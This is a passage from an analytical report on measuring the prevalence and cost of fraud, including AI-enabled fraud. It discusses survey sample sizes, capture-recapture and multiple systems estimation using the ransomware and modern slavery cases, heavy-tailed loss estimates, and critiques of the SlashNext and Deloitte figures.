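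Langton and colleagues made a cruder check by comparing totals. The survey implies that about 58,000 fraud victims complained to the FBI's IC3 in 2017, while IC3 received about 231,000 complaints about comparable frauds. The survey figure rests on only about a dozen respondents, but even a generous margin of error would not close the gap. Duplicate complaints and complaints about failed attempts explain some of the difference, and the rest could be victims whom the survey missed. For the Better Business Bureau, however, the survey implies more complaints (169,000) than the organisation's scam database contains (31,000). Respondents may have confused the Bureau with another body or complained to it in some other way. The comparison therefore can't show whether the survey's estimate of prevalence is too high or too low.

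### How many people a survey needs

Even a survey free of all these errors has trouble detecting a modest change. Suppose prevalence rises from 3.0 to 3.3 per cent between two surveys, each with a fresh random sample. The *power* of the comparison is the chance that it will detect the rise. For 80 per cent power, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of respondents needed in each survey is

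n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prevalences. With 0.030 and 0.033, the answer is about 53,000. The rarer the crime, the more people it takes to detect the same relative rise.

| Prevalence before | After a 10% rise | Respondents per survey |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.8% | 19,000 |
| 3% | 3.3% | 53,000 |
| 1.25% | 1.375% | 130,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |

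These numbers hold only if each respondent is drawn independently from the population. To save money, real surveys sample several people from the same household or area, who tend to have similar experiences. The published margin of error for the American fraud survey implies that it needed about 1.4 times as many people as a simple random sample of equal precision. With the same allowance, the 53,000 becomes about 77,000.

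A repeat of the American survey at its 2017 size could reliably detect a rise in the share of people defrauded from 1.25 to about 1.5 per cent, an increase of a fifth. In the worked example of uplift, AI raised losses from 92 to 100 units, or by less than 9 per cent. If the number of victims rose by the same percentage, a survey of this size would most likely miss it.

### What a survey could learn about AI

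Because the American supplement doesn't cover offenders' methods, Cantor and colleagues tested new questions for a future round, including how the victim first came across the fraud and whether the victim paid in cryptocurrency. The list of changes contains no question about AI. The English bulletin on fraud breaks incidents down by how the offender made contact, but gives no figure for AI.

Asking victims whether they think the offender used AI would measure what they believe, and most have little evidence to go on. In 79 per cent of the English fraud incidents, the victim and offender had no contact. The first contact was a telephone call in 39 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 8 per cent of all incidents, so few victims could have heard a cloned voice at that point. Even when no AI is involved, victims often don't know how the offender committed the crime. Cantor and colleagues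 cite a 2021 survey in which only 21 per cent of identity-theft victims knew how the thief had obtained their personal information.

It would be better to ask about things a victim can observe. Ruth can't tell whether software produced the voice, but she can say that the caller sounded like her grandson and that her grandson later denied calling. Interviewers could also ask whether the victim saw the other person on live video, or whether a celebrity appeared in the advertisement. Some of these cases would involve a human mimic or an edited clip. But the questions would mean much the same thing each year, whereas belief in AI involvement can rise with news coverage. Cantor and colleagues also recommend recording a short summary of each incident, which would let analysts recheck doubtful cases.

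The 2017 survey provides a baseline for Ruth's kind of fraud from before cheap voice cloning. Morgan estimates from it that 45,440 American adults lost money to someone posing as a family member, but that estimate is based on about ten respondents. If a new survey of the same size found twenty, the doubling would fall just short of statistical significance.

If surveys asked all respondents about recent suspicious calls, including those that failed, analysts could also compare how often people paid when they recognised the voice and when they did not. This would give some evidence on success rates, which a count of victims cannot provide. But people forget calls they hung up on, and offenders who clone voices may choose their targets more carefully, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of cloning.

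Researchers could link survey answers to bank records if respondents consent. The records would give the date and amount of each payment, which would correct telescoping and might reveal losses the person had forgotten. They would not show what the victim heard or read before paying. Respondents who consent may also differ from those who refuse, particularly if people refuse because they are ashamed of what the records would reveal.

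Surveys can also ask respondents about people they know, which statisticians call the *network scale-up method*. If 5,000 respondents know 300 people each, their answers cover 1.5 million acquaintances, with some overlap. If they mention 900 people who paid a caller with a familiar voice, that suggests a prevalence of 0.06 per cent. Asking the same 5,000 people only about themselves would turn up about three victims.

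The method depends on victims telling the people around them. In the American survey, 77 per cent had told family or friends, but their other acquaintances may not have heard. If only one acquaintance in five knows, the true prevalence is five times the estimate, so researchers would also have to measure that fraction to correct for it. Respondents would also be guessing at second hand whether AI was involved.

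Adding new questions to a survey can change the answers to old ones, for example by reminding people of more incidents. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics introduced a new version of its main crime survey in January 2024, it split the sample and ran the old and new questionnaires side by side. Doing the same for fraud would let analysts separate the effect of new wording from a real change in crime, but each half of the sample would have less statistical power to detect a real change.

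## Capture-recapture: estimating victims from overlapping lists

Because a survey finds victims by chance, it needs tens of thousands of interviews when the crime is rare. Banks, police forces and complaint sites already have lists of many fraud victims, and some victims appear on more than one list. *Capture-recapture* uses this overlap to estimate how many victims appear on none of them.

Biologists use capture-recapture to count fish. In an example from Cruyff, van Dijk and van der Heijden (2017), *The Challenge of Counting Victims of Human Trafficking*, a researcher catches 100 fish in a pond, tags them, puts them back and later catches another 100. If 20 of the second catch have tags, a fifth of the tagged fish were caught again. If the untagged fish had the same chance of being caught, the second catch is about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

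### Two lists

Suppose 1,000 people in one state pay callers who pose as their grandchildren in one year. A bank has records of 300 of them, the police have records of 100, and 30 people are on both lists. An analyst who sees only the lists can work out that the bank knows about 30 of the police's 100 victims, or 30 per cent. If the bank knows about 30 per cent of all victims too, its 300 cases imply a total of 1,000. With n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the lists, m for the number of people on both and N for the unknown total,

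m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists contain 370 different people, which leaves 630 on neither.

The formula depends on four assumptions. The population must be closed, meaning both lists draw on the same victims, in the same place and period. The analyst must match records correctly. The lists must be independent, so that being on one doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other. And on at least one list, every victim must have the same chance of appearing. The table shows how the estimate changes when each assumption fails, with the true number of victims set at 1,000 in every row.

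| What goes wrong | Bank list | Police list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 100 | 30 | 1,000 |
| The bank list runs into the next year and gains 100 cases | 400 | 100 | 30 | 1,333 |
| Misspelt names hide ten matches | 300 | 100 | 20 | 1,500 |
| The bank persuades 50 more customers to go to the police | 300 | 150 | 80 | 563 |
| Twenty victims get a refund from the bank and skip the police | 300 | 80 | 10 | 2,400 |
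| Victims with large losses are likelier to be on each list | 140 | 140 | 52 | 377 |

Anything that makes the overlap too small makes the estimate too high, and vice versa. False matches, such as two people with the same name being counted as one, make the overlap too large and therefore the estimate too low.

In the last row, 200 victims with large losses each have a 50 per cent chance of being on either list, while the other 800 have a 5 per cent chance. The overlap consists almost entirely of people with large losses, so the analyst concludes that the lists cover most victims. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, prove that with two lists this pattern always leads to an underestimate in large samples. The estimate is too high if the people most likely to be on one list are the least likely to be on the other, for instance because young victims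 complain to a platform and older ones to the police.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the overlap in this example would vary by chance, usually between 22 and 38, which gives estimates from about 790 to 1,360 victims.

### Three lists and log-linear models

A third list can show whether the first two are independent. In the case where the bank sends 50 extra customers to the police, suppose the third list comes from a complaint site that one victim in ten uses, whether or not they are on the other lists.

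| | On the complaint site | Not on the complaint site |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and police | 8 | 72 |
| Bank only | 22 | 198 |
| Police only | 7 | 63 |
| Neither bank nor police | 63 | unknown |

Among people on the complaint site, the analyst can see all four groups. The odds that a bank-list victim is also on the police list are 8 to 22, compared with 7 to 63 for a victim the bank doesn't know about. The first odds are 3.27 times the second, so the two lists are clearly linked. If the link is equally strong among people who are not on the complaint site, then

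(72 × unknown) / (198 × 63) = 3.27

and the unknown number is 567. Adding the 433 people on at least one list gives the correct total of 1,000, where the bank and police lists alone gave 563.

*Log-linear models* extend this reasoning to more lists. They express the logarithm of each expected count as the sum of a constant, one term for each list, and an *interaction* term for each pair of lists that may be linked. Three lists produce seven observed counts, enough to estimate the constant, three list terms and three pair terms. A three-way interaction would let the link between two lists vary with whether a person is on the third, but no count is left to estimate it, so the analyst has to assume it is zero. With three or more lists, the method is usually called *multiple systems estimation*.

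No amount of data on known victims can test that assumption, because it concerns people nobody has recorded. Binette and Steorts show how much the assumption matters. If the link between the bank and police lists were twice as strong among victims who reported to the complaint site as among those who didn't, the estimated number of unrecorded victims would be twice the true number.

Analysts often leave out pair terms too, because some of the counts are tiny. They compare models using scores such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which fall as the fit improves and rise with each extra term, so lower scores are better. Leaving out a pair term means assuming that those two lists are independent, given the other terms in the model.

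### Ransomware in the Netherlands

Meurs and colleagues used the method to estimate the number of ransomware attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. Their three lists came from police reports, the client records of the country's leading incident-response company, which helps victims recover, and leak sites, where ransomware groups publish the names or data of victims who don't pay. They matched the records by company name, size and date, and found 477 different attacks. The table shows the estimates from applying the two-list formula to each pair of lists. Small firms have up to 50 employees and large ones more than 250.

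| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Police and leak sites | 48 × 19 / 10 = 91 | 303 × 23 / 6 = 1,162 |
| Police and incident response | 48 × 11 / 10 = 53 | 303 × 23 / 9 = 774 |
| Incident response and leak sites | 11 × 19 / 3 = 70 | 23 × 23 / 7 = 76 |
| Attacks on at least one list | 57 | 332 |
| Meurs and colleagues' three-list model | 138 | 2,705 |

Two of these results are impossible, because they are lower than the number of attacks already on the lists. Ten of the incident-response company's 11 large clients were also on the police list, perhaps because the company encourages clients to report. Among small firms, the few that can afford incident response may also be the ones that ransomware groups choose to name. Lists linked in this way overlap more than the two-list formula assumes, which makes its estimates too low.

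Meurs and colleagues chose the model with the lowest BIC. It includes a link between the police and incident-response lists and one between the incident-response and leak-site lists that varies with company size, but no direct link between the police and leak-site lists. The table shows how the estimated number of attacks missing from every list changes under some of the other models they tried.

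| Model | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model | 81 | 131 | 2,373 |
| With a police–leak-site link added | 169 | 274 | 11,978 |
| With that link, and a police–response link that varies with size | 87 | 116 | 4,725 |
| Chosen model without the police–response link | 72 | 111 | 1,182 |

Adding a term for a link between appearing on the leak site and reporting to the police multiplies the small-firm estimate by five and doubles the others. AIC slightly favours including the term, while BIC slightly favours leaving it out. The link is plausible, since a firm that quietly pays the ransom may stay off the leak site and also avoid the police. Meurs and colleagues reject the larger model because its small-firm estimate is unrealistic. When they refitted it without small firms, it gave estimates of 81 and 130 for the other two groups, so they attribute the instability to the small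 firms. They consider their small-firm estimate unreliable and the other two reliable.

The estimate of 81 attacks on large firms also deserves some caution. Among large firms that were not clients of the incident-response company, 30 were on the police list only, 8 on leak sites only and 8 on both. The chosen model treats those two lists as independent within this group, which suggests about 30 × 8 / 8 = 30 unrecorded attacks and a total of 87. The model also uses data from the other size groups, but that doesn't obviously explain the lower estimate.

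The police list has 48 of the estimated 138 attacks on large companies, or about 35 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the share reported to the police as 41.4 per cent, but that is the share on at least one of the three lists (57 attacks), and a company can be on a leak site without telling anyone about the attack.

Meurs and colleagues compare their results with the Cybersecurity Monitor, a business survey by the Dutch national statistics office. They estimate the yearly risk of an attack at 1.3 per cent for large firms and 0.6 per cent for medium ones. The survey's averages for 2021 and 2022 are two to three times as high, at 3.2 and 1.9 per cent. Meurs and colleagues nevertheless call the results closely aligned, because the survey's rates for large firms (4.0 per cent in 2021 and 2.3 per cent in 2022) fall within the paper's interval of 2.1 to 4.7 per cent. But that interval covers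 only unrecorded attacks, and it covers all four years together. Adding the recorded attacks and dividing by four gives a yearly interval of about 1.1 to 1.7 per cent, which excludes both survey rates.

Meurs and colleagues suggest that some of the gap may arise because the survey includes failed attacks and companies affected through a supplier, which their lists leave out. The country has about 2,600 large firms, so the survey implies about 160 attacks on them in 2021 and 2022. Since 48 per cent of large victims said they had told the police, that would mean about 80 police reports, but the police list has only 48 such reports for all four years. Either the survey counts many incidents that the police would not record as ransomware attacks, or the list is missing many reports. The comparison supports the rough scale of the estimate for large firms, but it doesn't show that 138 is accurate.

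### The dispute over modern slavery

The best-known use of multiple systems estimation in crime statistics concerns forced labour and trafficking. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the UK's Home Office, estimated that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in 2013. He used lists from police, charities, local authorities and others, which contained 2,744 potential victims. Only 221 of them were on more than one list. The estimate became part of the case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

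In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019), Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues argued that the method could not support such a figure. They first objected that the analysts had used the same data to choose which pairs of lists to link and to calculate the margin of error, without accounting for uncertainty in that choice. They simulated 10,000 sets of lists with a known total, and the 95 per cent intervals contained that total only 39.1 per cent of the time. Including a term for every pair of lists raised this to 94.4 per cent, but on the real data that model gave an interval of about 6,200 to 20,800 victims.

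They also objected that three-way interactions had been left out without explanation. When they started with a model that included these terms and dropped those that did not improve the AIC, they estimated 5,552 victims, about half the official figure. The intervals around the two estimates did not overlap.

A similar discrepancy appeared in the Netherlands. An initial study estimated 17,800 trafficking victims for 2014, with an interval of 14,000 to 23,900. Cruyff and colleagues then added five more years of data and allowed for each victim's age, sex and type of exploitation, which lowered the 2014 estimate to about 8,000. They see the drop as a reason to include such characteristics, because different organisations find different kinds of victim. Whitehead and colleagues took it to mean that at least one of the intervals was seriously misleading.

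Defenders of the method replied in a letter, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). Its signatories include Cruyff and van der Heijden, co-authors of the ransomware study. The critics summarise and answer the letter's points in *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020). The defenders objected that the simulations should have used a model without the four pair terms that the original analysis had found unnecessary. The critics answered that the method should work whatever the truth is, and that nobody had justified ignoring three-way interactions. They conceded that a newer way of calculating intervals was promising. It widens the UK range to between 9,300 and 14,300, and in the one published test its intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time.

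Silverman has since qualified the estimate too. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that some reasonable ways of choosing a model would pick one of these. His new method gave more stable results. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, called the original work "always tentative" and its estimate probably too low. He doubted that repeating the work would allow a meaningful comparison, because the data sources had changed and the Act had probably changed how victims came to appear in them.

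Binette and Steorts tested the method on known totals. They treated one list as the whole population and estimated its size from the people on it who also appeared on other lists. The UK local authorities' list, for example, has 94 people, of whom 40 are on another list. Across the usable data sets, the typical estimate was between 14 and 39 per cent too low, depending on the statistical method, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true total in 60 to 90 per cent of cases. These results are encouraging for such small lists, but everyone in the tests was known to at least one organisation, unlike the people the method is supposed to count. Binette and Steorts also calculated how moderate differences in victims' chances of appearing on lists affect the estimate. In their example, the estimate was about half the true number, and using six lists instead of three made almost no difference.

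Official bodies have reached different conclusions about the technique. The Office for National Statistics said in *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that no suitable method existed to count victims accurately, and it advised against repeating the 2014 exercise. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime published a manual on the technique, *Monitoring human trafficking prevalence through multiple system estimation* (2022). In October 2025 a review for the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK*, recommended the technique as the cheapest and least biased way to measure modern slavery as a whole, with a new estimate every three years. The University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, with which Silverman has been affiliated, produced the review.

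The critics are right that the published intervals were too narrow, and Silverman's own reanalysis largely supports them on the choice of model. An estimate that can halve under another defensible model may still show that most victims are unknown to the authorities, but it is too imprecise to detect a change of 8 or 9 per cent, the amount AI added to losses in the worked example of uplift.

Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the number of known victims instead. For fraud, that would bring back the problem of changing reporting rates, since a better complaint form can suddenly raise that number by a quarter.

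### Lists that could serve for AI fraud

No published study appears to have used overlapping lists to estimate the number of victims of AI-enabled fraud. *An Overview of Research Methods to estimate the (financial) magnitude of fraud* (Lensvelt-Mulders, van Gils and van der Heijden, 2001) included capture-recapture with police files among the options for measuring fraud in general. Fraud researchers have come closer to counting offenders this way than victims. For a master's thesis, Macdonald (2016) used related methods to estimate the number of buyers, sellers and money launderers on three websites for stolen financial data, and found that few of them appeared on more than one site.

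Several kinds of organisation have records that could serve as lists of victims.

| Source | Whom it could list | Who would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and payment companies | Customers who dispute a payment or whose payment looks suspicious | People who paid in cash or whose payment looked normal |
| Police | Victims who go to the police | Most victims, especially those with small losses |
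| Complaint sites such as IC3 | Victims who fill in a form | People who don't know the site exists |
| Social media and messaging platforms | Users who report an account, or who wrote to one that the platform later removed | Victims whom the offender reached by telephone |
| Cryptocurrency tracing | Owners of wallets that sent money to known scam addresses | Victims who paid another way or to an unknown address |

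Bank monitoring and cryptocurrency tracing are especially useful because they can detect victims who have told nobody. Police records and complaint sites both depend on victims coming forward, so they are likely to contain the same kind of person. However, a tracing firm records wallets, not names, so an exchange would have to identify the owners before anyone could match them to a police file.

**Referrals between lists.** Banks tell customers to go to the police, and the FBI copies many IC3 complaints into Consumer Sentinel. Analysts would have to remove copied complaints before measuring the overlap, because the copies give no information about how many victims are missing from both databases. Victims whom one organization refers to another are harder to deal with. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that direct referrals often violate the assumption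 of no three-way interaction, which can seriously bias estimates even with three or more lists.

The complaint-site example worked because the site's users were no more likely than other victims to go to the police. Suppose instead that half of them would go to the police unprompted, compared with 5 per cent of other victims, and that the bank persuades a fifth of its customers who would not otherwise go. The bank's referrals then raise police reporting more among people who don't use the site, so the link between bank and police reports is stronger in that group. The three-list calculation gives about 550 victims instead of 1,000.

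Meurs and colleagues could match ransomware cases by company name, but individuals are harder to match. Ruth Ames might be listed as "R. Ames" at the bank and by telephone number on a platform, and her daughter might have filed the police report. Privacy law may also prevent a bank from sharing customers' names. Organisations can use the same procedure to convert names or account numbers into codes and compare only the codes, but one misspelling changes the code and hides the match. When the overlap is small, one missed match can change the estimate substantially. If Meurs and colleagues had missed one of the ten large firms on both the police and leak-site lists, the two-list estimate would have risen from 91 to 101.

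Agencies may have to change how they store records too. The Home Office merges repeat referrals of the same person into one record, and the Rights Lab review says this must stop before anyone can use the data for a new estimate. Fraud agencies also try to delete duplicates, which makes sense for counting complaints but removes the overlap that capture-recapture needs.

Capture-recapture can't count victims who have no chance of being on any list. If 300 of 1,000 victims gave cash to a fake charity and never found out it was fake, no list could include them, and even a perfect application of the method would estimate 700. Some people who know they were defrauded won't admit it. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) cites research in which only about half of known fraud victims acknowledged the fraud. Victims who don't acknowledge it might still appear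 in bank records, but they are unlikely to be on any list that relies on complaints.

**AI labels vary between lists.** An estimate of AI-enabled fraud would need to identify the AI cases as well as the victims. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, gives conditions for a two-list estimate, including that every case is real and that both sources define a case in the same way. AI labels meet neither condition. Suppose 1,000 frauds involve AI. A bank has records of 400, the police have records of 200, and 80 are on both lists. The table shows the estimates we would get by using only the cases that each organisation labels as AI.

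| Labelling | Bank | Police | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI case gets the label | 400 | 200 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Each organisation misses half, at random | 200 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Each misses half, and both miss the same cases | 200 | 100 | 40 | 500 |
| Random misses, plus 100 false labels at the bank and 50 at the police | 300 | 150 | 20 | 2,250 |

If the bank and the police miss AI cases at random, the estimate only becomes less precise, because each case has a lower chance of being on a list. But their misses are unlikely to be random, because both will tend to overlook chatbot-written emails and notice fake celebrity videos. Cases wrongly labelled as AI are worse if they rarely appear on both lists, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimate.

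The Dutch trafficking data show this last problem. Around 2012 the border police listed people who showed any sign of trafficking, including some who had probably chosen sex work freely. Few of these people appeared on other lists. Cruyff and colleagues think this inflated their estimates for 2011 and 2012, and the number of recorded cases fell once the border police adopted stricter criteria. If a police force suddenly began to label every suspicious call as AI, estimates of AI fraud could show a similar false surge.

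Statisticians have started to adapt capture-recapture to unreliable labels. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), for example, deals with errors in diagnosis. A simpler option is to match the lists first, without regard to AI, and then have one team apply the same test for AI to a sample of the matched and unmatched cases. The analysts could then estimate AI cases and other cases separately, as Meurs and colleagues did for companies of different sizes. These estimates would still count the cases that involved AI, without measuring how much misuse AI added.

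### Using one platform's reports

A platform can attempt something similar using only its own data, because several users may report the same offender. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (Pihur, 2022) describes a method developed for Snapchat. It uses the number of offenders reported once, twice and so on to estimate how many were never reported.

If most reported accounts have only one report, either few targets report or most offenders have few targets. Pihur distinguishes between these explanations by assuming that the number of targets per offender follows a power law, in which most offenders have a few targets and a small number have very many. The model also assumes that targets report independently and with the same average probability. In simulations, the estimates were close to the true values when more than 1 per cent of targets reported, but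 varied widely at 1 per cent. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, and the paper gives no estimate for Snapchat.

These assumptions would be harder to meet for fraud. When a platform removes an account after its first few reports, it cuts off later reports, so the account seems to have reached fewer people than it did. A scam compound can also spread its targets across hundreds of accounts. If AI lets a compound run more accounts with fewer targets each, the pattern of reports will change even if the number of victims doesn't.

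Fraud against companies may be the easiest place to try capture-recapture with lists from several organisations. Company names are simpler to match than people's, and banks, police and insurers may all have records of a payment ordered by someone impersonating an executive. Investigators could examine emails or call recordings from a sample of cases to decide whether AI was involved. The lists might have only a few dozen firms in common, so the researchers would need to publish the estimates from every plausible model, not just the one they prefer.

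## Money totals and industry fraud statistics

Surveys and capture-recapture estimate the number of victims. To estimate the total money lost, an analyst must multiply that number by the average loss, which can depend heavily on a few very large losses. This makes the totals much less reliable than the victim counts.

### How one answer can add a billion dollars

Suppose a survey asks 5,000 people, who represent 200 million adults, how much they lost to fraud in the past year. Each respondent stands for 40,000 adults, so the analyst multiplies every reported dollar by 40,000. If 150 respondents report losing an average of $1,000 each, the survey estimates 6 million victims and $6 billion in losses. If one more respondent falsely claims to have lost $25,000, the estimated number of victims rises by 40,000, or less than 1 per cent, but the estimated loss rises by $1 billion, or 17 per cent.

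Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), use this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody should trust the loss estimates that cybercrime surveys produce. They start from the premise that a few people suffer most of the losses. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. Florêncio and Herley model it with a Pareto curve, on which the share of the total held by the top fraction P of people is

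W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

where a smaller α (always above 2) means more concentration. With α = 2.32, which roughly fits household wealth in the United States, the top 1 per cent hold 33 per cent of the total. Cybercrime losses look more concentrated than that. In one set of complaints to the FBI's IC3, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575, which on this curve would give the top 1 per cent of complainants 78 per cent of the money.

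The official American fraud survey of 2017 has the same problem. Morgan reports a mean loss of $1,090 and a median of $200. If losses followed the Pareto curve with that mean and median, the top 1 per cent of victims would account for about 64 per cent of losses, and only six or seven of the survey's 640 or so victims would be in that group.

Even if everyone tells the truth, a survey can easily miss the few people with the largest losses. Suppose one in 10,000 of a country's 200 million adults loses $500,000 to a fake trading platform. That is 20,000 victims and $10 billion in losses. A random survey of 5,000 adults has a 61 per cent chance of reaching none of these victims, and its estimate of their losses would then be zero. If it reaches one, the estimate is $20 billion, and if it reaches two, $40 billion.

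Survey estimates also rely on answers that nobody verifies. In a 2006 FTC identity theft survey of nearly 5,000 people, the analysts threw out two answers, one of them a claim of $999,999 for stolen "intellectual property". Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, more than tripling it. Some surveys also ask victims how much the thief obtained, which most can only guess.

Finally, errors in the answers do not cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. A victim who hides a $1,000 loss lowers the total in the first example by $40 million, so it would take 25 such victims to offset the one false claim of $25,000.

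Florêncio and Herley go too far in concluding that the bias is always upward. Totals can also be too low, because some victims forget their losses or keep quiet about them, and most small surveys will miss the largest losses, as in the trading-platform example. Their argument is more convincing as a case that the totals are unstable. The FTC's estimates of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. Nobody could tell from a series that varies this much whether AI had added 8 or 9 per cent.

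### What the remedies cost

Analysts can limit the effect of false answers by trimming, or capping or discarding the largest answers. With a cap of $10,000, the false claim would add $400 million instead of $1 billion. But the cap would also reduce a real loss of $500,000 to $10,000, and losses of at least $10,000 make up 93 per cent of the money in the FTC's complaint data. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance caps extreme losses in its American survey and estimates $64.8 billion a year in losses. The Consumer Federation of America cites the cap as a reason its figure for scams, $97.9 billion, is higher.

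A single false claim hardly changes the median, but the median can't be used to calculate a total. Multiplying the 2017 survey's median of $200 by its 3.04 million victims gives $0.6 billion, while the survey's own total is $3.2 billion. The median is more useful as a warning that losses are concentrated among a few victims, and Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any estimate reported without a median or some other measure of concentration. They consider ordinary surveys infeasible once the mean exceeds about 4.12 times the median, which they say is the ratio for US wealth. However, 4.12 appears to be the mean of their fitted curve, whose ratio of mean to median is only about 2.4, so their limit may be too high.

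Interviewers can verify large losses by calling back everyone who reports one and asking to see a bank statement. This takes time, and some victims will refuse, perhaps those who are most embarrassed. The analyst must then either drop what may be the most important answers or keep them unchecked.

A confidence interval is easy to publish, but the usual formula relies on the spread of answers in the sample. If a survey happened to miss every $500,000 victim, the interval would not reflect the missing $10 billion. It also does not account for false answers.

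Another option is to sample the extremes separately. The US Survey of Consumer Finances once combined 3,824 randomly chosen households with 438 from two very rich groups, with median net worths of $50 million and $300 million. A fraud survey could similarly add a separate sample of bank customers who had made unusually large transfers to new recipients. This would need the banks' cooperation and would miss people who paid in other ways.

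### Losses, defence spending and other costs

In 2011 the British government published an estimate that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Detica, part of the defence company BAE, had attributed £21 billion of this to losses by companies, mainly from espionage and stolen business secrets. Many experts and journalists disbelieved the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of academics what the evidence would support.

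*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates three costs that other estimates lump together. These are *direct losses* to the victim, *indirect losses* to society at large, such as lost trust in online banking, and *defence costs*, which include spam filters, antivirus software and policing. They can differ enormously for the same crime. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

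Firms are now buying deepfake detectors, and each purchase adds to the cost of AI fraud, broadly defined, even if no offender ever targets the buyer. A total that includes defence costs could therefore rise while victims' losses fall.

Anderson and colleagues chose not to add up the cost estimates in their table. The rows for purely computer-based crimes in the UK come to about $170 million a year, less than the $210 million for online card fraud alone, and many of the entries are very rough. For some crimes they had only British figures, which they scaled up to the world using Britain's 5 per cent share of global GDP. They were confident only about orders of magnitude, with tax and welfare fraud costing each citizen hundreds of dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and typical new computer crimes tens of cents.

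The follow-up seven years later, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found what Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, called "pretty much the same result". Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because payments had grown even faster. Someone who saw only the fraud total might have looked for a new criminal technology to explain the increase.

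### SlashNext's 1,265 per cent

SlashNext (2023), which sells software for filtering malicious messages, announced in October 2023 that phishing emails had risen by 1,265 per cent since the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. SlashNext's chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence". Security Boulevard went further in the headline of *SlashNext* (2023), writing that ChatGPT had "led to" the jump.

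SlashNext counted messages that its own systems detected. A rise of 1,265 per cent means the final count was 13.65 times the starting count. If SlashNext scanned four times as much email at the end of the period as at the start, a 3.4-fold rise in phishing per message scanned would be enough to produce this figure. If its detection software also improved, the real rise would be smaller still. *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023), by the analyst firm Osterman Research, points out that SlashNext gave an average of 31,000 attacks a day but not the number of emails it had examined.

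Other counts of phishing declined over the same period. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) shows that phishing websites fell from a record 1.62 million in the first quarter of 2023 to about 1.00 million in the third. Distinct email campaigns also fell, from more than 40,000 a month to about 32,000. Neither figure measures the number of emails sent, and SlashNext classed 68 per cent of its phishing emails as text-based business email compromise, which needs no website. But SlashNext also reported a 967 per cent rise in attempts to steal passwords, which usually require a website.

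The link to ChatGPT is even weaker. If people had kept writing as many phishing emails as before and AI had written all the extra ones, AI would have written about 93 per cent of the total by the third quarter of 2023. Even in April 2025, Hao and colleagues' minimum estimates were only 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise. These minimums make the 93 per cent figure unlikely, though they don't rule it out.

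### Deloitte's $40 billion

The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push fraud losses in the United States to $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte's *Deepfake banking fraud risk on the rise* opens with the case of a Hong Kong employee who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. A reader could therefore easily mistake the $12.3 billion in fraud losses for losses to deepfakes.

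Deloitte's figure for 2023 appears to cover nearly all the online crime reported to the FBI. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) rose 33 per cent to $16.6 billion in 2024, which puts 2023 at about $12.5 billion. According to AI CERTs, a training company, Deloitte scored 26 types of IC3 complaint for their exposure to generative AI and then simulated three scenarios. When the FBI began to label AI cases, it found $893 million in losses for all of 2025.

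News outlets changed the description of the forecast as it spread. Auto Finance News wrote of "losses tied to gen AI" rising from $12.3 billion, which counts the entire 2023 baseline as AI fraud. Quartz called the same sums banking losses, although much of the money reported to IC3 belongs to individuals and companies other than banks.

Deloitte's forecast for total losses may well come true. IC3 recorded $20.9 billion in 2025, which implies growth of about 30 per cent a year from Deloitte's baseline, close to the forecast rate of 32 per cent. (At exactly 32 per cent, losses would reach $37 billion in 2027, not $40 billion.) Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives $22 billion as the conservative scenario for 2027, and losses had almost reached that by 2025. But even if the forecast of the total is correct, we would learn little from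 it about AI's contribution. To measure uplift, Deloitte would need a second forecast for a world without generative AI, and the difference between the two would depend almost entirely on the risk scores its analysts had assigned.

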